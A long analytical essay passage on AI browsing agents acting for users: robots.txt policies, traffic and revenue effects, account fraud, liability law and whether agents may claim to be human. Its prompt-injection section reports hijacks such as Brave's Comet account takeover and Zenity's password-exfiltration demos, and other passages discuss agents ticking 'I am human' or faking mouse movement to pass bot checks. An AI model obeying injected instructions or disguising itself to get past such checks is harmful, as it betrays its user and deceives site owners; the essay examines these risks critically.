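Anthropic takes the opposite position. It says all three of its bots, including the one that fetches pages for users, follow robots.txt and won't try to bypass CAPTCHAs on the sites they crawl. A separate document covers the browsers it hosts to carry out users' tasks. The table combines the two companies' documentation with Search Engine Journal's account of Perplexity's policy.

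| Company | Training bot | Search bot | Bot for users' requests | Does robots.txt apply to users' requests? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPTBot | OAI-SearchBot | ChatGPT-User | It "may not" |
| Anthropic | ClaudeBot | Claude-SearchBot | Claude-User | Yes |
| Perplexity | None listed | PerplexityBot | Perplexity-User | Generally not |

OpenAI's reason is fairly good when a site's robots.txt file blocks all bots at once. Many owners wrote such files with crawlers in mind, and Ana's browser doesn't consult robots.txt when she types in an address. The reason is much weaker when the file blocks ChatGPT-User by name, because that bot visits only when a user has asked for something, and the owner has refused those visits.

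Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Says Robots.txt May Not Apply To ChatGPT’s Fetch Bot* (2026) reports figures for the first half of 2026 from TollBit, a company that monitors bots and sells AI companies licences to publishers' content. More sites disallowed ChatGPT-User in robots.txt than any other bot of its kind, but it reached disallowed pages on nearly half of the European sites that had listed it. TollBit counts every request to a disallowed page as a bypass, even if the bot's operator has said that it doesn't consider itself bound by robots.txt.

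Most site owners haven't disallowed the newer fetchers. TollBit found that 9% of European sites and 26% of North American sites disallowed Claude-User. Claude can't retrieve pages from those sites to answer a question, but a competitor that ignores robots.txt may be able to. Anthropic's policy therefore makes Claude less useful to its users on those sites, which gives other providers a commercial reason not to copy it.

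### How much traffic comes from users' questions?

When a site blocks AI bots for using too much capacity, training crawlers may be causing most of the load. In Cloudflare's own review of its 2025 data, training crawlers sent up to 32 times as many requests as user-triggered bots, though SecurityBrief UK gives the multiple as 25.

That was the highest ratio of the year, and it probably fell later. User-triggered traffic grew more than 21-fold between January and early December, while OpenAI's training crawler, which heavily influenced the training total, peaked in June and finished November only slightly above where it began. Together, AI bots other than Googlebot made an average of 4.2% of the web page requests Cloudflare handled.

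These figures cover only sites that use Cloudflare, and they miss some of the agents that matter most here. Comet's requests, for example, can pass for a person's (TollBit, *State of the AI Bots*, 2025).

More recent figures suggest that users' questions account for a growing share of AI bot traffic. TechRadar's *AI bot web traffic is closing in on human usage, experts warn* reports that TollBit found training crawls fell by about 15% between the second and fourth quarters of 2025, while visits by bots that retrieve pages to answer questions rose by about 33%. By the end of the year, TollBit was seeing one AI visit for every 31 human visits, up from one for every 200 at the start.

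SEOmator's *Monthly AI Crawler Report* (2026), a vendor's reading of Cloudflare's public data, puts training at 44% of AI-bot traffic in September 2026. That is below the June peak of 52.6% but about the same as in January, so the data don't show a steady decline. The shift is clearer at OpenAI, whose search and user-triggered bots went from about a fifth of its requests in January to 45% in September.

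The largest growth figure reflects a very low starting point. Fortune (2026) reports, using 2025 data from the security firm HUMAN, that traffic from agents that click links and fill in forms grew by 7,851% in a year, or almost 80-fold. *Agents Surf the AI-Written Web* (2026) notes that this traffic remained a tiny percentage of the total, and HUMAN attributed 67.5% of AI-driven traffic to training crawlers.

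### Server load

Total traffic doesn't show how much load a single question puts on a site. The platforms that told Pattison and colleagues that agents produce 20 times a human's traffic were describing a single query. User-triggered agents can be a small part of all AI traffic and still make far more requests per question than a person would.

Suppose 1,000 people ask their agents which dishwasher is quietest, and each agent opens 20 pages of the same review site. The site receives 20,000 requests, and perhaps nobody sees an advert. It would have received 1,000 if each person had opened one page by hand, or if each agent had opened one page on each of the same 20 sites. The extra load therefore depends on how many pages each agent opens per site, as well as how many it opens in total.

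Timing matters too. Spread over a month, 20,000 requests amount to about one every two minutes, which hardly any site's operator would notice. If they all arrive within an hour, the site has to handle five or six a second, which might slow down a small site.

A site can manage server load by limiting how quickly any visitor may request pages, regardless of whom the visitor serves. Anthropic also supports a robots.txt instruction for its bots to wait between requests. Pattison and colleagues count server load among the legitimate reasons for restricting agents. They note, though, that training scrapers still cause most of it, and their principles wouldn't protect those scrapers from bans.

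American courts have taken server load seriously when a site could point to its effects. In eBay v. Bidder's Edge (2000), an auction aggregator's crawler generated about 1.5% of eBay's daily traffic. The court treated the crawling as trespass to chattels, which means interfering with someone's movable property, and ordered the aggregator to stop. In Intel v. Hamidi (2003), Intel lost its case against a man who had emailed tens of thousands of its employees without damaging or impairing its servers. Pattison and colleagues, who discuss both cases, say that such claims remain rare and difficult because the platform has to show harm.

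The provider could reduce the load by fetching the 20 pages once and answering all 1,000 people from its copy. The site would then receive 20 requests instead of 20,000. But the provider would be storing pages to answer people who hadn't yet asked, as a search index does, which makes this design the hardest to defend as one person reading a page, even though it puts the least load on the server.

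### Lost revenue

For a site funded by advertising, losing readers may be a bigger problem than the extra load. Suppose, using invented prices, that the review site earns 10 dollars for every 1,000 pages people view with adverts and spends 5 cents to serve 1,000 pages. If 1,000 people read one page each, it earns 10 dollars and spends 5 cents. If their agents fetch 20,000 pages instead, it spends a dollar and may earn nothing. The site loses less if some of those people would never have visited, but a modest fall in readers can still cost it more than the extra requests do.

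An agent that books Ana's table brings the restaurant a customer, so the owner gets what she put the page up for. Advertisers pay a publisher of free articles for readers' attention, and an agent that reads the articles for Ana doesn't bring any. The purpose version of the delegated-human argument, on which the owner has no good reason to refuse the agent, is therefore considerably weaker for reading than for booking.

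Cloudflare has built this distinction into its defaults. Its categories for AI traffic now include "Agent", which Cloudflare (2026) defines as automated activity "acting in real time on a person's behalf". This covers chatbots that fetch pages and agents that use browsers, so it includes most delegated agents. Since 15 September 2026, domains new to Cloudflare have by default blocked Agent and Training bots on pages with adverts, while letting Search bots in. Engadget's *Cloudflare will filter out web crawlers that serve AI companies* (2026) adds that free accounts would switch to these settings too unless they opted out. Under these defaults, an agent is blocked from pages with adverts even when it is acting for a real person.

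Search engines have a better claim to enter because they send readers back. In 2025 Cloudflare measured how many pages each company's bots requested for every visit its services sent to sites. Google's ratio ranged from about 3 to 30. OpenAI's reached 3,700, and Anthropic's generally stayed between 25,000 and 100,000 later in the year. These ratios include training crawls, so they understate what a site gets back from fetches for users. They still help explain why publishers don't expect AI companies to replace their lost readers.

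A site could also charge for the visit. In 2025, Cloudflare introduced a scheme that let sites block AI crawlers unless the companies behind them paid, and it has since revised the scheme under the name Pay Per Use. Pattison and colleagues expect that agents will eventually negotiate small payments themselves, because an agent can judge whether an article is worth a few cents without taking up its user's time. If the payment matched what the adverts would have earned, the publisher would lose no revenue.

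### The comparison with ad blockers

People who defend agents often reply that readers don't owe a site their attention. Pattison and colleagues point out that ad-blocking extensions are legal, and argue that an agent has the same effect on advertising revenue. They conclude that protecting one model of advertising isn't a good enough reason to ban agents. They also find the complaint about lost revenue hollow when it comes from large platforms that are themselves accused of republishing news sites' work and taking the revenue.

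The comparison is a good answer to the objection that Ana cheats the publisher by not looking at its adverts, since she could have skipped them with an ad blocker or by looking away. But her right to block adverts doesn't oblige the publisher to serve her. It can put its articles behind a subscription for ordinary business reasons. Step 3 of the delegated-human argument requires that the owner have no good reason to refuse, and the law on ad blockers doesn't establish that.

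Cloudflare instead replies that browsers are a long-standing compromise between readers and publishers, in which people can install ad blockers but browser makers have gradually restricted what those extensions can do. An AI agent that fetches the raw data without displaying the page avoids this compromise. That is true of a chatbot's fetcher, but less true of an agent like Comet, which works in the user's own browser. Comet may load the adverts normally, so the site may be paid even though the advertiser has bought space that no person looked at.

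A reader with an ad blocker still visits the site, where she sees its name and may follow a link to another article or subscribe. Someone who reads only an agent's summary might not learn where the information came from. Pattison and colleagues acknowledge this problem and cite research finding that AI agents often credit only a fraction of the pages they visit. They want providers to keep attribution central to their products.

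Their principles also allow an exception, permitting restrictions based on cost if agents reduced advertising income too quickly for publishers to develop another way to earn money. Cloudflare warns that sites may otherwise require an account before anyone can read anything. Ana would then have to log in to read articles that are now open to her, whether or not she uses an agent.

### What the provider keeps

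Some people who dislike AI scraping don't object to an agent fetching an article for one reader. In *Fighting bots is fighting humans*, Werdmuller objects mainly to companies that copy articles into training data without the writer's knowledge and outside the licence terms. He points out that many of these writers live "on a shoestring", while the companies stand to make a fortune.

The delegated-human argument answers this complaint if the agent reads the page and answers Ana's question, and its provider keeps nothing from the page. Perplexity says this is how its agents work. If the provider also adds the page to a training set, it goes beyond what Ana delegated and uses her question as cover for collecting what its training crawler would have taken.

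A promise not to train on fetched pages is therefore important, but providers don't always make one where a site owner would look for it. OpenAI's documentation says that ChatGPT-User doesn't crawl the web automatically or decide what appears in search. It also says that OpenAI doesn't train its foundation models on data from the bot that checks advertisers' pages, but it makes no such statement about ChatGPT-User. The omission isn't evidence that OpenAI trains on pages ChatGPT-User fetches, but it leaves publishers with no promise in the documentation to rely on.

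"Keeping nothing" also has to cover more than the original page. A provider might delete the article but store the conversation in which its model summarised it, and later train on that conversation. Or it might save the answer and give it to the next person who asks about quiet dishwashers. In both cases the provider keeps benefiting from the publisher's work after Ana has finished with it.

A publisher can tell from a signed request which company fetched the page, but not what the company did with it afterwards.

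Some sites may prefer to restrict how their content is used instead of who can access it. On 30 October 2026 Anthropic began to recognise a machine-readable signal, based on a draft from the Internet Engineering Task Force, that sites can use to object to AI training on their content. A publisher that minds training but not individual readers could use the signal and still let Ana's agent in, though it would have to trust the provider to comply.

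## Does the user's authorization protect accounts against fraud?

Ana can read a dishwasher review without an account, but her agent has to log in and pay to buy the dishwasher. Her authorization is only limited help to the shop in preventing account fraud at that point. Ana knows she sent the agent, but the shop sees only a correct password and a visitor that behaves like a program. It would see the same thing if a thief's program logged in with her password.

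### Frauds at login, sign-up and checkout

Many people reuse passwords, so a list stolen from one site will open some accounts on others. Thieves run programs that try the whole list, a fraud called credential stuffing. Suppose, with invented figures, that Ben buys 100,000 stolen passwords and one in 200 works at a particular shop, which gets him into 500 accounts. If the shop sets a puzzle before each attempt and he pays a service 1 cent to solve each one, he spends $1,000, or $2 per account. The puzzle then protects only accounts worth less than $2 to him.

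Each success is an account takeover. Ben can order goods with the saved card, spend the owner's loyalty points, or change the password to lock her out. He can also open fake accounts to collect new-customer discounts or post reviews. He can make a tiny purchase with each of a batch of stolen cards to find out which still work. The shop may later have to refund those purchases and pay a fee for each dispute.

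Most of these frauds depend on repetition, whereas Ana's agent logs in to one account and pays with one card. A shop can often tell the two apart by counting attempts, unless Ben spreads his attempts over many network addresses. Account takeover is harder to detect this way, because a thief who already has the right password needs to log in only once.

### Why Ana's agent looks like a thief

Suppose Ana's agent runs on its provider's computers. It logs in from a data centre, using a browser that has never visited the shop's site. It goes straight to one product and enters a new delivery address, because the dishwasher is a present for Ana's mother. A careful fraud team would find every part of this suspicious.

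An agent can also work in Ana's own browser. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a paper for the OpenID Foundation, which develops login standards, says it is "nearly impossible" to tell such an agent's actions from the user's. So the shop probably wouldn't notice if somebody else took control of Ana's agent.

As more customers use agents, automation becomes a less reliable sign of fraud. Suppose 100 thieves a day log in to a shop with correct passwords and automated behaviour. If 100 customers a day also send agents, half of the automated logins are thefts, and the shop has a good case for blocking them all. If 9,900 customers send agents, only 1% are thefts. Blocking them all would then turn away 99 customers for every thief stopped, but letting them all in would still give thieves access to 100 accounts a day.

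South wants agents to carry credentials that identify both the user and the agent. Those credentials would help the shop distinguish Ana's agent from Ben's program, but they would not show that the agent was still doing what Ana had asked.

### When someone else instructs the agent

Prompt injection means placing text or images where an AI agent will read them, to make it follow instructions from someone other than the person it acts for. On his blog Educated Guesswork, Rescorla explains that a model receives its user's instructions and the material it is working on as one stream of text, and doesn't reliably keep them apart. In his example, an employer asks a model to rate a job applicant whose CV begins "very highly, like 10/10", and the model gives the applicant ten out of ten.

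A hotel could try the same trick on its own booking page to sell a more expensive room. Rescorla thinks this would add little risk, since the hotel could already lie about its cheap rooms. The trick is more useful on a site that lists many owners' properties, where one owner could steer the agent away from the others. Amazon's store has the same weakness because other companies sell there too.

An attacker can take over a user's account, not just win a booking. In August 2025, *Agentic Browser Security*, by Chaikin and Sahib of the browser maker Brave, described Brave's demonstration against Perplexity's AI browser, Comet. A user asked Comet to summarise a web page, which let an attacker take over the user's Perplexity account. Perplexity made an initial fix within two days, but Brave found it incomplete, and found after publishing that the problem still wasn't fully solved. Brave's *Unseeable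 prompt injections in screenshots* (October 2025) reported further flaws in Comet and in another AI browser, Fellou. Brave was building a competing agent, and its demonstration showed that the attack worked but not that thieves were using it.

The delegated-human argument depends on the agent doing the user's task and staying within her permissions. In Brave's demonstration, that stopped being true moments after the user asked for the summary. A human check at login wouldn't have helped, because the user was already logged in and could have passed it herself.

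Authorization can also lapse without an attack. Ana may change her mind halfway through a task that her agent has shared with other agents. South warns that, in some designs, there is no clear and immediate way to withdraw the other agents' permission when the first agent's is withdrawn.

Ana herself might type her password into a fake login page, so it would be unreasonable to demand that an agent be impossible to fool. Fox News' *OpenAI admits AI browsers face unsolvable prompt attacks* reports that OpenAI compares prompt injection to scams, which companies can reduce but not eliminate. But different people fall for different scams, while thousands of agents may run on the same model. Anthropic points out that a single hidden instruction on a public page can compromise any agent that reads it.

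### How well current agents resist

Anthropic's July 2026 safety report on Claude Opus 5 includes a test of agents that use a browser. Attackers had ten attempts in each of 129 scenarios. Anthropic ran the test without safeguards and again with "auto mode", which looks for injected instructions in what the agent reads and separately blocks dangerous actions. The table gives the results for models using extended thinking.

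| Model | Successful attempts, no safeguards | Scenarios with a success, no safeguards | Successful attempts, auto mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 31.5% | 81 of 129 | 0.08% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 29.7% | 71 of 129 | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3.70% | 11 of 129 | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.93% | 9 of 129 | 0% |

Opus 5 did much better than Opus 4.8. Greater capability alone doesn't seem to make a model resistant, since Mythos 5, one of Anthropic's most powerful models, did far worse than Sonnet 5 without safeguards. The tested product always has some protection, but Anthropic's comparison left out the middle level that people get when they don't use auto mode.

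The zeros are encouraging but don't prove that there is no risk. If each attempt independently had a 1 in 500 chance of success, 1,290 attempts would still all fail about 8% of the time. At that success rate, an instruction that reached a million agents would hijack about 2,000 of them. On the other hand, Anthropic's attackers could refine their methods against the test, which real attackers usually can't do against a product.

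Other companies' agents may be less resistant. Anthropic also reports results from a benchmark that the security company Gray Swan built with British and American government institutes and several AI developers. Attackers had a 2.0% chance of succeeding within 15 attempts against Anthropic's Opus 5, compared with 16.5% against Meta's Muse Spark and 20.0% against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic tested its own models without extra safeguards and the others as their makers offered them to the public, so the setup doesn't obviously favour Claude, but the company is still reporting on itself and its competitors.

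Newer models have since replaced these. OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra as "significantly more robust to prompt injections" than GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 says the model did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every prompt injection test the company reported. A shop would struggle to use such statements to rank agents. When VentureBeat compared the safety documents for an earlier set of models, Anthropic had published injection results for four kinds of agent work, OpenAI for one and Google for none.

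At the Black Hat conference in August 2026, researchers from the security company Zenity reported flaws in all five AI browsers and extensions they tested, according to SC Media's *Agentic anarchy*. They got Comet to hand over every password in a user's password manager, and Anthropic's browser extension to send phishing emails. They also got OpenAI's Atlas browser to order a cheap item from Amazon and then get Amazon's shopping assistant, Rufus, to swap it for an Xbox. Google fixed everything the researchers reported, while the other companies said they couldn't reproduce some flaws, already knew of them or didn't think them worth fixing.

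Zenity's demonstrations and Anthropic's percentages can both be accurate. The demonstrations show what a skilled attacker can do after looking for a weakness, and the percentages estimate how often a particular set of attacks works. Neither measures how often customers lose money.

### Asking Ana before the agent pays

Since some attacks will succeed, Chaikin and Sahib recommend that an agent always ask its user before it does anything sensitive, such as sending an email. Similarly, a shop can ask Ana to confirm the purchase when her agent tries to pay. This protects her better than a CAPTCHA when the agent enters the site, because it checks the step that could cost her money.

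Ana has to confirm the purchase herself. Many shops send a one-time code by email, but an agent that can read her inbox can enter the code without her. Zenity's researchers used Anthropic's extension to get into accounts this way. A request on her phone that shows the product, the price and the delivery address would be safer, provided the agent can't answer it.

Ana also has to read the approval request, but South expects people with many agents to get so many requests that they approve them by reflex. A shop could ask only when a purchase is unusual, such as one with a new address or a large payment, and not when she reorders her usual detergent. This would work without the shop having to determine whether Ana, her agent or Ben had logged in.

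### Amazon's security case against Comet

Amazon made security part of its case against Perplexity. In his letter, Kaba cites press reports that Comet was vulnerable to prompt injection and phishing. In one report, Comet opened a malicious site from an obvious phishing email and asked its user for her bank login. Kaba adds that Comet makes such risks harder for Amazon to manage by disguising itself as Chrome.

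Rescorla agrees that someone who hijacked Comet could buy goods on a customer's account or post fake reviews. But he argues this is no worse than what an attacker could do with a serious flaw in an ordinary browser, and browser makers fix such flaws in almost every release. He doubts that security alone explains the lawsuit, and asks whether Amazon also worries about browser makers who are slow to fix flaws.

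Amazon's motives are open to question, particularly because agents can ignore the sponsored products that Amazon earns money from. But the risk from agents could be serious even if no retailer has ever sued a browser maker over a security flaw.

Rescorla is probably right about how bad the worst outcome could be, but the comparison is less informative about how often it will happen. He notes that a working attack on an ordinary browser is valuable, so few criminals would use one just to buy an iPad, and he concedes that this would change if prompt injection were cheap and easy. Anthropic's results suggest that its difficulty and expense vary enormously between agents. Browser makers can also usually fix a particular vulnerability permanently, while OpenAI and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre have said that prompt injection may never go away completely.

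Amazon's evidence is weak in a different way. The reports show that Comet had security problems, but Kaba doesn't name any Amazon customer in his letter who lost money because of them. Some attacks would have to come through Amazon's own pages, for example in a seller's product photos, and Rescorla thinks these are the hardest for a browser to prevent. Amazon could look for them itself, although he isn't optimistic about current detection methods.

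Kaba's complaint that Comet disguises itself as Chrome is more persuasive. If Amazon could tell the two apart and learned that one version of Comet was easy to hijack, it could ask customers using that version for extra confirmation. It still wouldn't know whether a particular agent had been hijacked. So the security evidence gives Amazon a good reason to want Comet to identify itself, but a much weaker reason to refuse every agent, including those that resist attacks well.

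### Who pays when an agent buys the wrong thing?

Suppose nobody attacks Ana's agent, but it orders a dishwasher that is too wide for her mother's kitchen. Ana will probably have to pay. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every US state has adopted, software can form a contract even if no person reviews what it does. The Act lets a customer undo some mistakes she makes when dealing with a shop's automated system, but the provision doesn't mention mistakes made by software acting for her.

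In practice, Ana would try to return the dishwasher. European Union law gives consumers 14 days to cancel most online purchases without a reason, so it hardly matters whether a person or a program chose the wrong model. The law exempts some services booked for a fixed date, such as concerts and restaurant meals, and there an agent's mistake could cost her the full price.

If an attacker hijacks the agent and has the dishwasher sent to himself, Ana's position is better but less certain. The US Truth in Lending Act limits a cardholder's liability for unauthorized use of a credit card to $50. The Electronic Fund Transfer Act sets similar limits for debit cards, but a customer who is slow to report the loss can owe much more.

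Under both laws, a customer's protection depends on what counts as authorized. Under the debit card rules, a customer who gives someone her card is generally responsible for what that person does with it until she tells the bank that the person is no longer authorized. This works for cases like a nephew who borrows a card and spends too much. A bank could argue that Ana likewise gave her agent access and must accept the result. She could answer that the attacker made the purchase, that she never gave him access and that she received no benefit. Her argument seems stronger, but Congress wrote both laws decades before such agents existed, and she might have trouble proving that an attack took place.

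If the bank refunds her, the shop may have to pay. Under the card networks' usual rules, the seller bears the loss when a cardholder disputes an online purchase as fraudulent, unless the buyer's identity passed an approved check at the time. The shop could lose both the dishwasher and the money because of a flaw in software it didn't choose. This gives shops a legitimate financial reason to be cautious about agents, even when they would gladly sell to the people who send them.

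The agent's provider can do the most to prevent a hijacking but may pay nothing when one happens. Kaba says that Perplexity's terms disclaim any responsibility for data security, though he was writing as a lawyer for Perplexity's opponent. A provider could promise to reimburse customers and shops for purchases that a hijacked agent makes. Shops would then have much less reason to turn the agent away, and the provider would lose money whenever its safeguards failed.

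## Are sites owed an honest answer about automation even when the agent does no harm?

Suppose Ana's agent books one table, resists every attack, and comes from a provider that has agreed to pay for the agent's mistakes. Ana turns up and pays for her dinner. If the agent ticked "I am human" while booking, the restaurant owner lost nothing by believing it. The owner may still have a complaint, depending on how much honesty the agent owed her.

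At the least, an agent might have a duty not to lie, which would forbid it to say that it is human. A stricter duty would also forbid it to mislead the site in other ways, such as by moving the mouse pointer unsteadily to imitate a person's hand. The strictest duty would require the agent to tell the site that it is automated even if nobody asks. An agent that fills in a form that doesn't check whether the user is human hasn't lied or disguised itself, but it hasn't disclosed that it is automated.

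A program may not believe anything, so it is doubtful whether it can lie. But the provider decides how its agent describes itself and whether it ticks such boxes, and Ana can tell it to leave them to her. So the agent's duties are duties of the provider and Ana.

### The owner's right to choose her customers

In its complaint against Perplexity, quoted in Educated Guesswork, Amazon claims a "right to know and control who is accessing its private servers". The restaurant owner can make a more modest claim. She may generally decide whom to serve, within the limits of discrimination law, and she can't decide properly if she is given false information. If she wants bookings only from people using the site themselves, an agent that says it is human replaces her decision with its provider's.

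A site owner's complaint about being deceived doesn't depend on harm. A cook who falsely tells a vegetarian that the soup contains no meat wrongs her even if she enjoys it and never finds out, because he overrode her decision about what to eat. A restaurant owner's preference that people, not agents, use her site matters far less than that, but the decision is still hers.

It matters little that no person reads the tick. The owner made her decision when she put up the box, and the software only applies it, so a false answer defeats her decision just as a lie told to her in person would. Similarly, in English criminal law, a person can make a false representation under the Fraud Act 2006 to a device that responds without human involvement, so the lack of a human recipient is not by itself a defence. The offence also requires dishonesty and an intention to gain or cause loss, so Ana would be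 very unlikely to commit it by booking her own dinner.

The right to choose gives less support to a duty to disclose. The owner might also like to know whether Ana has booked a second restaurant as a backup, but Ana needn't volunteer that. Nor does Ana need to disclose automation until the owner indicates that she cares about it. A "Verify you are human" box is a fairly clear indication, but a check that came as a default setting of a hosting package is weaker evidence because the owner may not know it is there.

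### Lying to a checkbox

In *Lying* (1978), the philosopher Sissela Bok argued that anyone tempted to lie should first look for a truthful way to get the same result. If there is none, the liar needs an excuse she could defend openly to reasonable people, including those she would deceive. A provider would find this hard, because it would have to announce that its agents call themselves human whenever it considers them harmless. Site owners would object that this wasn't the provider's judgement to make. The agent usually has a truthful alternative too, since it can leave the box for Ana to tick.

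Bok's test doesn't rule out every false tick. Suppose a blind woman needs to renew a prescription, the pharmacy's page offers only picture puzzles, and nobody answers the phone. If she explained why her agent had called itself human, most pharmacists would probably accept her reason.

Bok was concerned with statements meant to deceive somebody, though, and a tick may never give anyone a false belief, because a program reads it and nobody looks at it again. The philosopher Seana Shiffrin's account of lying in *Speech Matters* (2014) fits this case better. She holds that you lie when you assert something you don't believe while presenting it as what you believe, whether or not you fool anyone. On her account, lies are wrong because they damage sincere speech, which people need in order to learn what is in each other's minds. The tick can therefore be a lie even if the site's owner never sees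 it, because she asked the question and arranged for software to take the answer.

Shiffrin also recognises settings, such as a play, in which people have good reason not to take statements at face value. Someone could argue that the checkbox has become one of these, since the software decides mostly on other signals and people tick false statements all the time, such as "I have read the terms and conditions." But a false tick on the terms still gives the site the customer's agreement, which is mainly what it wanted, whereas a site that accepts a program's tick on "I am human" admits the kind of visitor it was trying to keep out.

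### Misleading a site without a false statement

Many newer checks don't involve a question, so an agent can pass them without asserting anything. Pattison and colleagues note that agents can now avoid the mouse and scrolling patterns that gave earlier bots away. A provider that adds random tremors to the pointer only to make its agent look human is trying to mislead the site, but there is no such attempt when an agent scrolls like a person simply because it is reading down the page.

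Amazon's case against Perplexity is harder to classify. The complaint accuses Perplexity of sending requests that "falsely represented themselves as requests from authenticated, logged-in customers". Those requests did come from the browsers of logged-in customers, so the account information was accurate. If Perplexity misled Amazon, it did so by letting Amazon assume that the customer was doing the clicking.

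In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), the philosopher T. M. Scanlon defends a principle against carelessly leading people to form false expectations about what one will do. The principle applies only when they stand to lose something significant by relying on those expectations. Ana turns up and pays, as the owner expected, so a disguised agent that did no harm wouldn't breach the principle.

Site owners have a better argument under Scanlon's more general test, which is whether anyone could reasonably reject a principle that permitted the conduct. In practice, a principle that let harmless agents disguise themselves would let providers disguise any agents they believed were harmless. Some providers would be wrong, and site owners would be harmed. Ana would lose little if owners rejected the principle, because she could usually pass the check herself.

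### Cover for harmful programs

A disguised agent can also make it harder for sites to catch harmful programs. Suppose a site can recognise automation but can't tell what it is for, and each day it receives visits from 900 harmless agents and 100 harmful programs. If none of them discloses anything, a site that blocks them all turns away nine harmless agents for every harmful program.

If a fraction d of the harmless agents disclose that they are automated, the harmful share of the undisclosed automated visits is 100/(100 + 900(1 − d)).

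| Harmless agents that disclose | Harmless agents still hidden | Harmful share of hidden automation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 900 | 10% |
| 50% | 450 | 18% |
| 90% | 90 | 53% |
| 99% | 9 | 92% |

When 99% of delegated agents disclose, the site can block hidden automation and turn away few harmless agents. But disclosure by the first half of agents raises the harmful share of hidden automation by only 8 percentage points, while going from 90% to 99% raises it by 39. An agent that discloses early helps the site very little and may get itself blocked. The argument therefore supports a rule for all providers better than it supports expecting one provider to go first. Harmful programs could also claim to be delegated agents, so sites would need some way to verify the claim.

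An agent in Ana's own browser may not look automated at all, so it blends in with human visitors rather than with other programs. Site operators who suspect this may set everyone harder puzzles or require an account, which makes the site harder for people to use. This argument depends only on what the site's software can infer from its traffic, not on a person reading the agent's answers, so it is the most robust of the arguments when a machine does the checking.

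### Someone to answer for mistakes

Ana's agent gives the restaurant her name and telephone number, so the owner knows who to call if the party doesn't arrive. Those details help less if a fault in the provider's software makes 300 agents book the wrong Friday at restaurants across the city. If the agents don't disclose that they are automated, each owner sees what look like a few careless customers, and nobody complains to the company that could fix the fault.

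A site owner needs the provider's name to complain, so an agent that identifies itself only as "automated" hasn't told her enough. But she needs the name only when something goes wrong, so a record that let her trace the agent afterwards could work as well as an announcement on arrival. It also doesn't matter that nobody was watching when the agent came in, since a person will later look for whoever is responsible.

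Accountability gives an especially good reason not to lie, because a false "I am human" sends the site's owner to Ana with a complaint about something she didn't do. It gives a weaker reason for disclosure when an agent only reads a public page, because much less can go wrong and a human reader wouldn't have to give her name either.

### What the defenders of delegation require

Pattison and colleagues want sites to let delegated agents in, but they ask for more openness than a bare duty to disclose would require. Their transparency principle requires an agent to identify both itself and its principal, except where the principal could have visited anonymously. They also consider it illicit for an agent to enter a space under spoofed credentials.

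The main argument for disclosure is practical. An agent that enters a paywalled site with a valid login but no identifying information looks the same as a malicious bot. The site has no way to tell that the agent is acting for a user, so an agent that claims access as a user's delegate has to show that it is one. This is a good argument against a provider that relies on the entitlement version of the delegated-human argument while hiding its agents. It is weaker against someone who uses an agent to open a public page and claims no special right for it.

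The paper is less clear about whether an agent must also state its purpose. The introduction and conclusion include this requirement, but the section on transparency treats it as part of the requirement that an agent stay within its task. That may be enough when Ana's agent makes a booking, because the request itself shows the purpose. It is less adequate when an agent collects prices, because they could be for Ana's shopping or for a rival shop.

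Pattison and colleagues want sites, too, to disclose which access they allow, what they block and why. If a site slows down Ana's agent without telling her, she may blame the agent and switch to a worse one. They argue that the FTC could find deception if a company advertises unrestricted access but secretly blocks agents, as long as knowing this would affect customers' decisions. They think transparency rules are the most likely of their proposals to become law. They would prefer a single federal statute but think states might act sooner.

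Pattison and colleagues present the duties of sites and agents together but don't say what an agent should do when a site ignores its own. A site that deceives agents has a weaker complaint when an agent stays silent about being automated. But a lie by the agent would undermine the common identification system that Pattison and colleagues want, which other sites also depend on.

### When a human agent may keep quiet

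Human agents have long been allowed to say much less than this. If Ana's colleague buys a painting for her without mentioning her, lawyers call Ana an undisclosed principal. Dempster (2022), in *The Undisclosed Principal Doctrine*, explains that she can enforce the contract even though the seller never knew she existed. He quotes the English judge Lord Justice Diplock as saying that in an ordinary commercial deal, the agent may assume the other side is willing to deal with anyone. The assumption fails if the other side shows it is unwilling, or if the circumstances should have made this clear.

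In Said v. Butt, an English case from 1920, a man who had quarrelled with a theatre's management got a friend to buy him a ticket for a first night. The theatre refused to admit him, and he lost his lawsuit because the real buyer's identity mattered at a first night, where the managers chose who could attend.

American law has similar rules, set out in the Restatement (Third) of Agency, a summary of the common law that lawyers often consult. Under section 6.03, an undisclosed principal is a party to the contract unless the contract excludes her. Under section 6.11, if the agent falsely denies acting for anyone, the other side may cancel the contract, but only if the agent or the principal had notice that the other side would not have dealt with the principal.

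The Supreme Court of Pennsylvania applied an earlier version of that rule in *Hirsch v. Silberstein* (1967). The Hirsches had sold a building plot next to their home to Silberstein for $10,000. According to their estate agent, he said that he would build a house there and live in it. Mr Hirsch visited Silberstein's workplace, ordered a business report on him and decided he would make "a desirable neighbor". Silberstein had been acting all along for the Crosses, who were Black, and he transferred the plot to them on the day the sale went through.

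The court refused to undo the sale. It accepted that Silberstein may have falsely suggested he was buying for himself, but found no evidence that the Hirsches would have refused to sell to the Crosses, and the Hirsches denied any prejudice. The judges added that the Hirsches would have lost whatever their reasons, because they had received the agreed price and suffered no damage that the law recognised.

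These rules would suit Ana's agent fairly well. It could book without disclosing that it was automated if the restaurant had shown no objection to automation. If the page said "no bots" and the agent claimed to be human, the owner could cancel the booking. But the booking would stand, even if the agent had falsely claimed to be human, as long as the owner had no objection to agents.

The comparison has serious limits, however. In all these cases, the hidden fact was who stood behind the buyer, whereas Ana's agent gives her name and hides only that it is a program. A person who deals with Silberstein at least knows that he is a human being who can feel embarrassed, change his mind and be sued. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006) defines agency as a relationship between two persons who both agree to it, and software can't be a party to that. The institute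 describes the edition that the Pennsylvania court quoted as completely superseded.

Staying silent also has legal consequences. Dempster explains that a party who discovers an undisclosed principal may choose to sue either the principal or the agent. Under the Restatement, the principal also can't rely on private instructions that gave the agent less authority than the other party would reasonably have expected. Ana's software can't be sued, so to give sites the same protection, a provider that hid its agent's nature would have to accept liability for what the agent did, as though the provider had been the customer.

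Some acts can't be delegated. Under the Restatement, an agent's performance of such an act doesn't count as the principal's. A colleague may buy a painting for Ana, but he can't take her driving test for her. A human check seems closer to the driving test, because its result is useless unless a human takes it.

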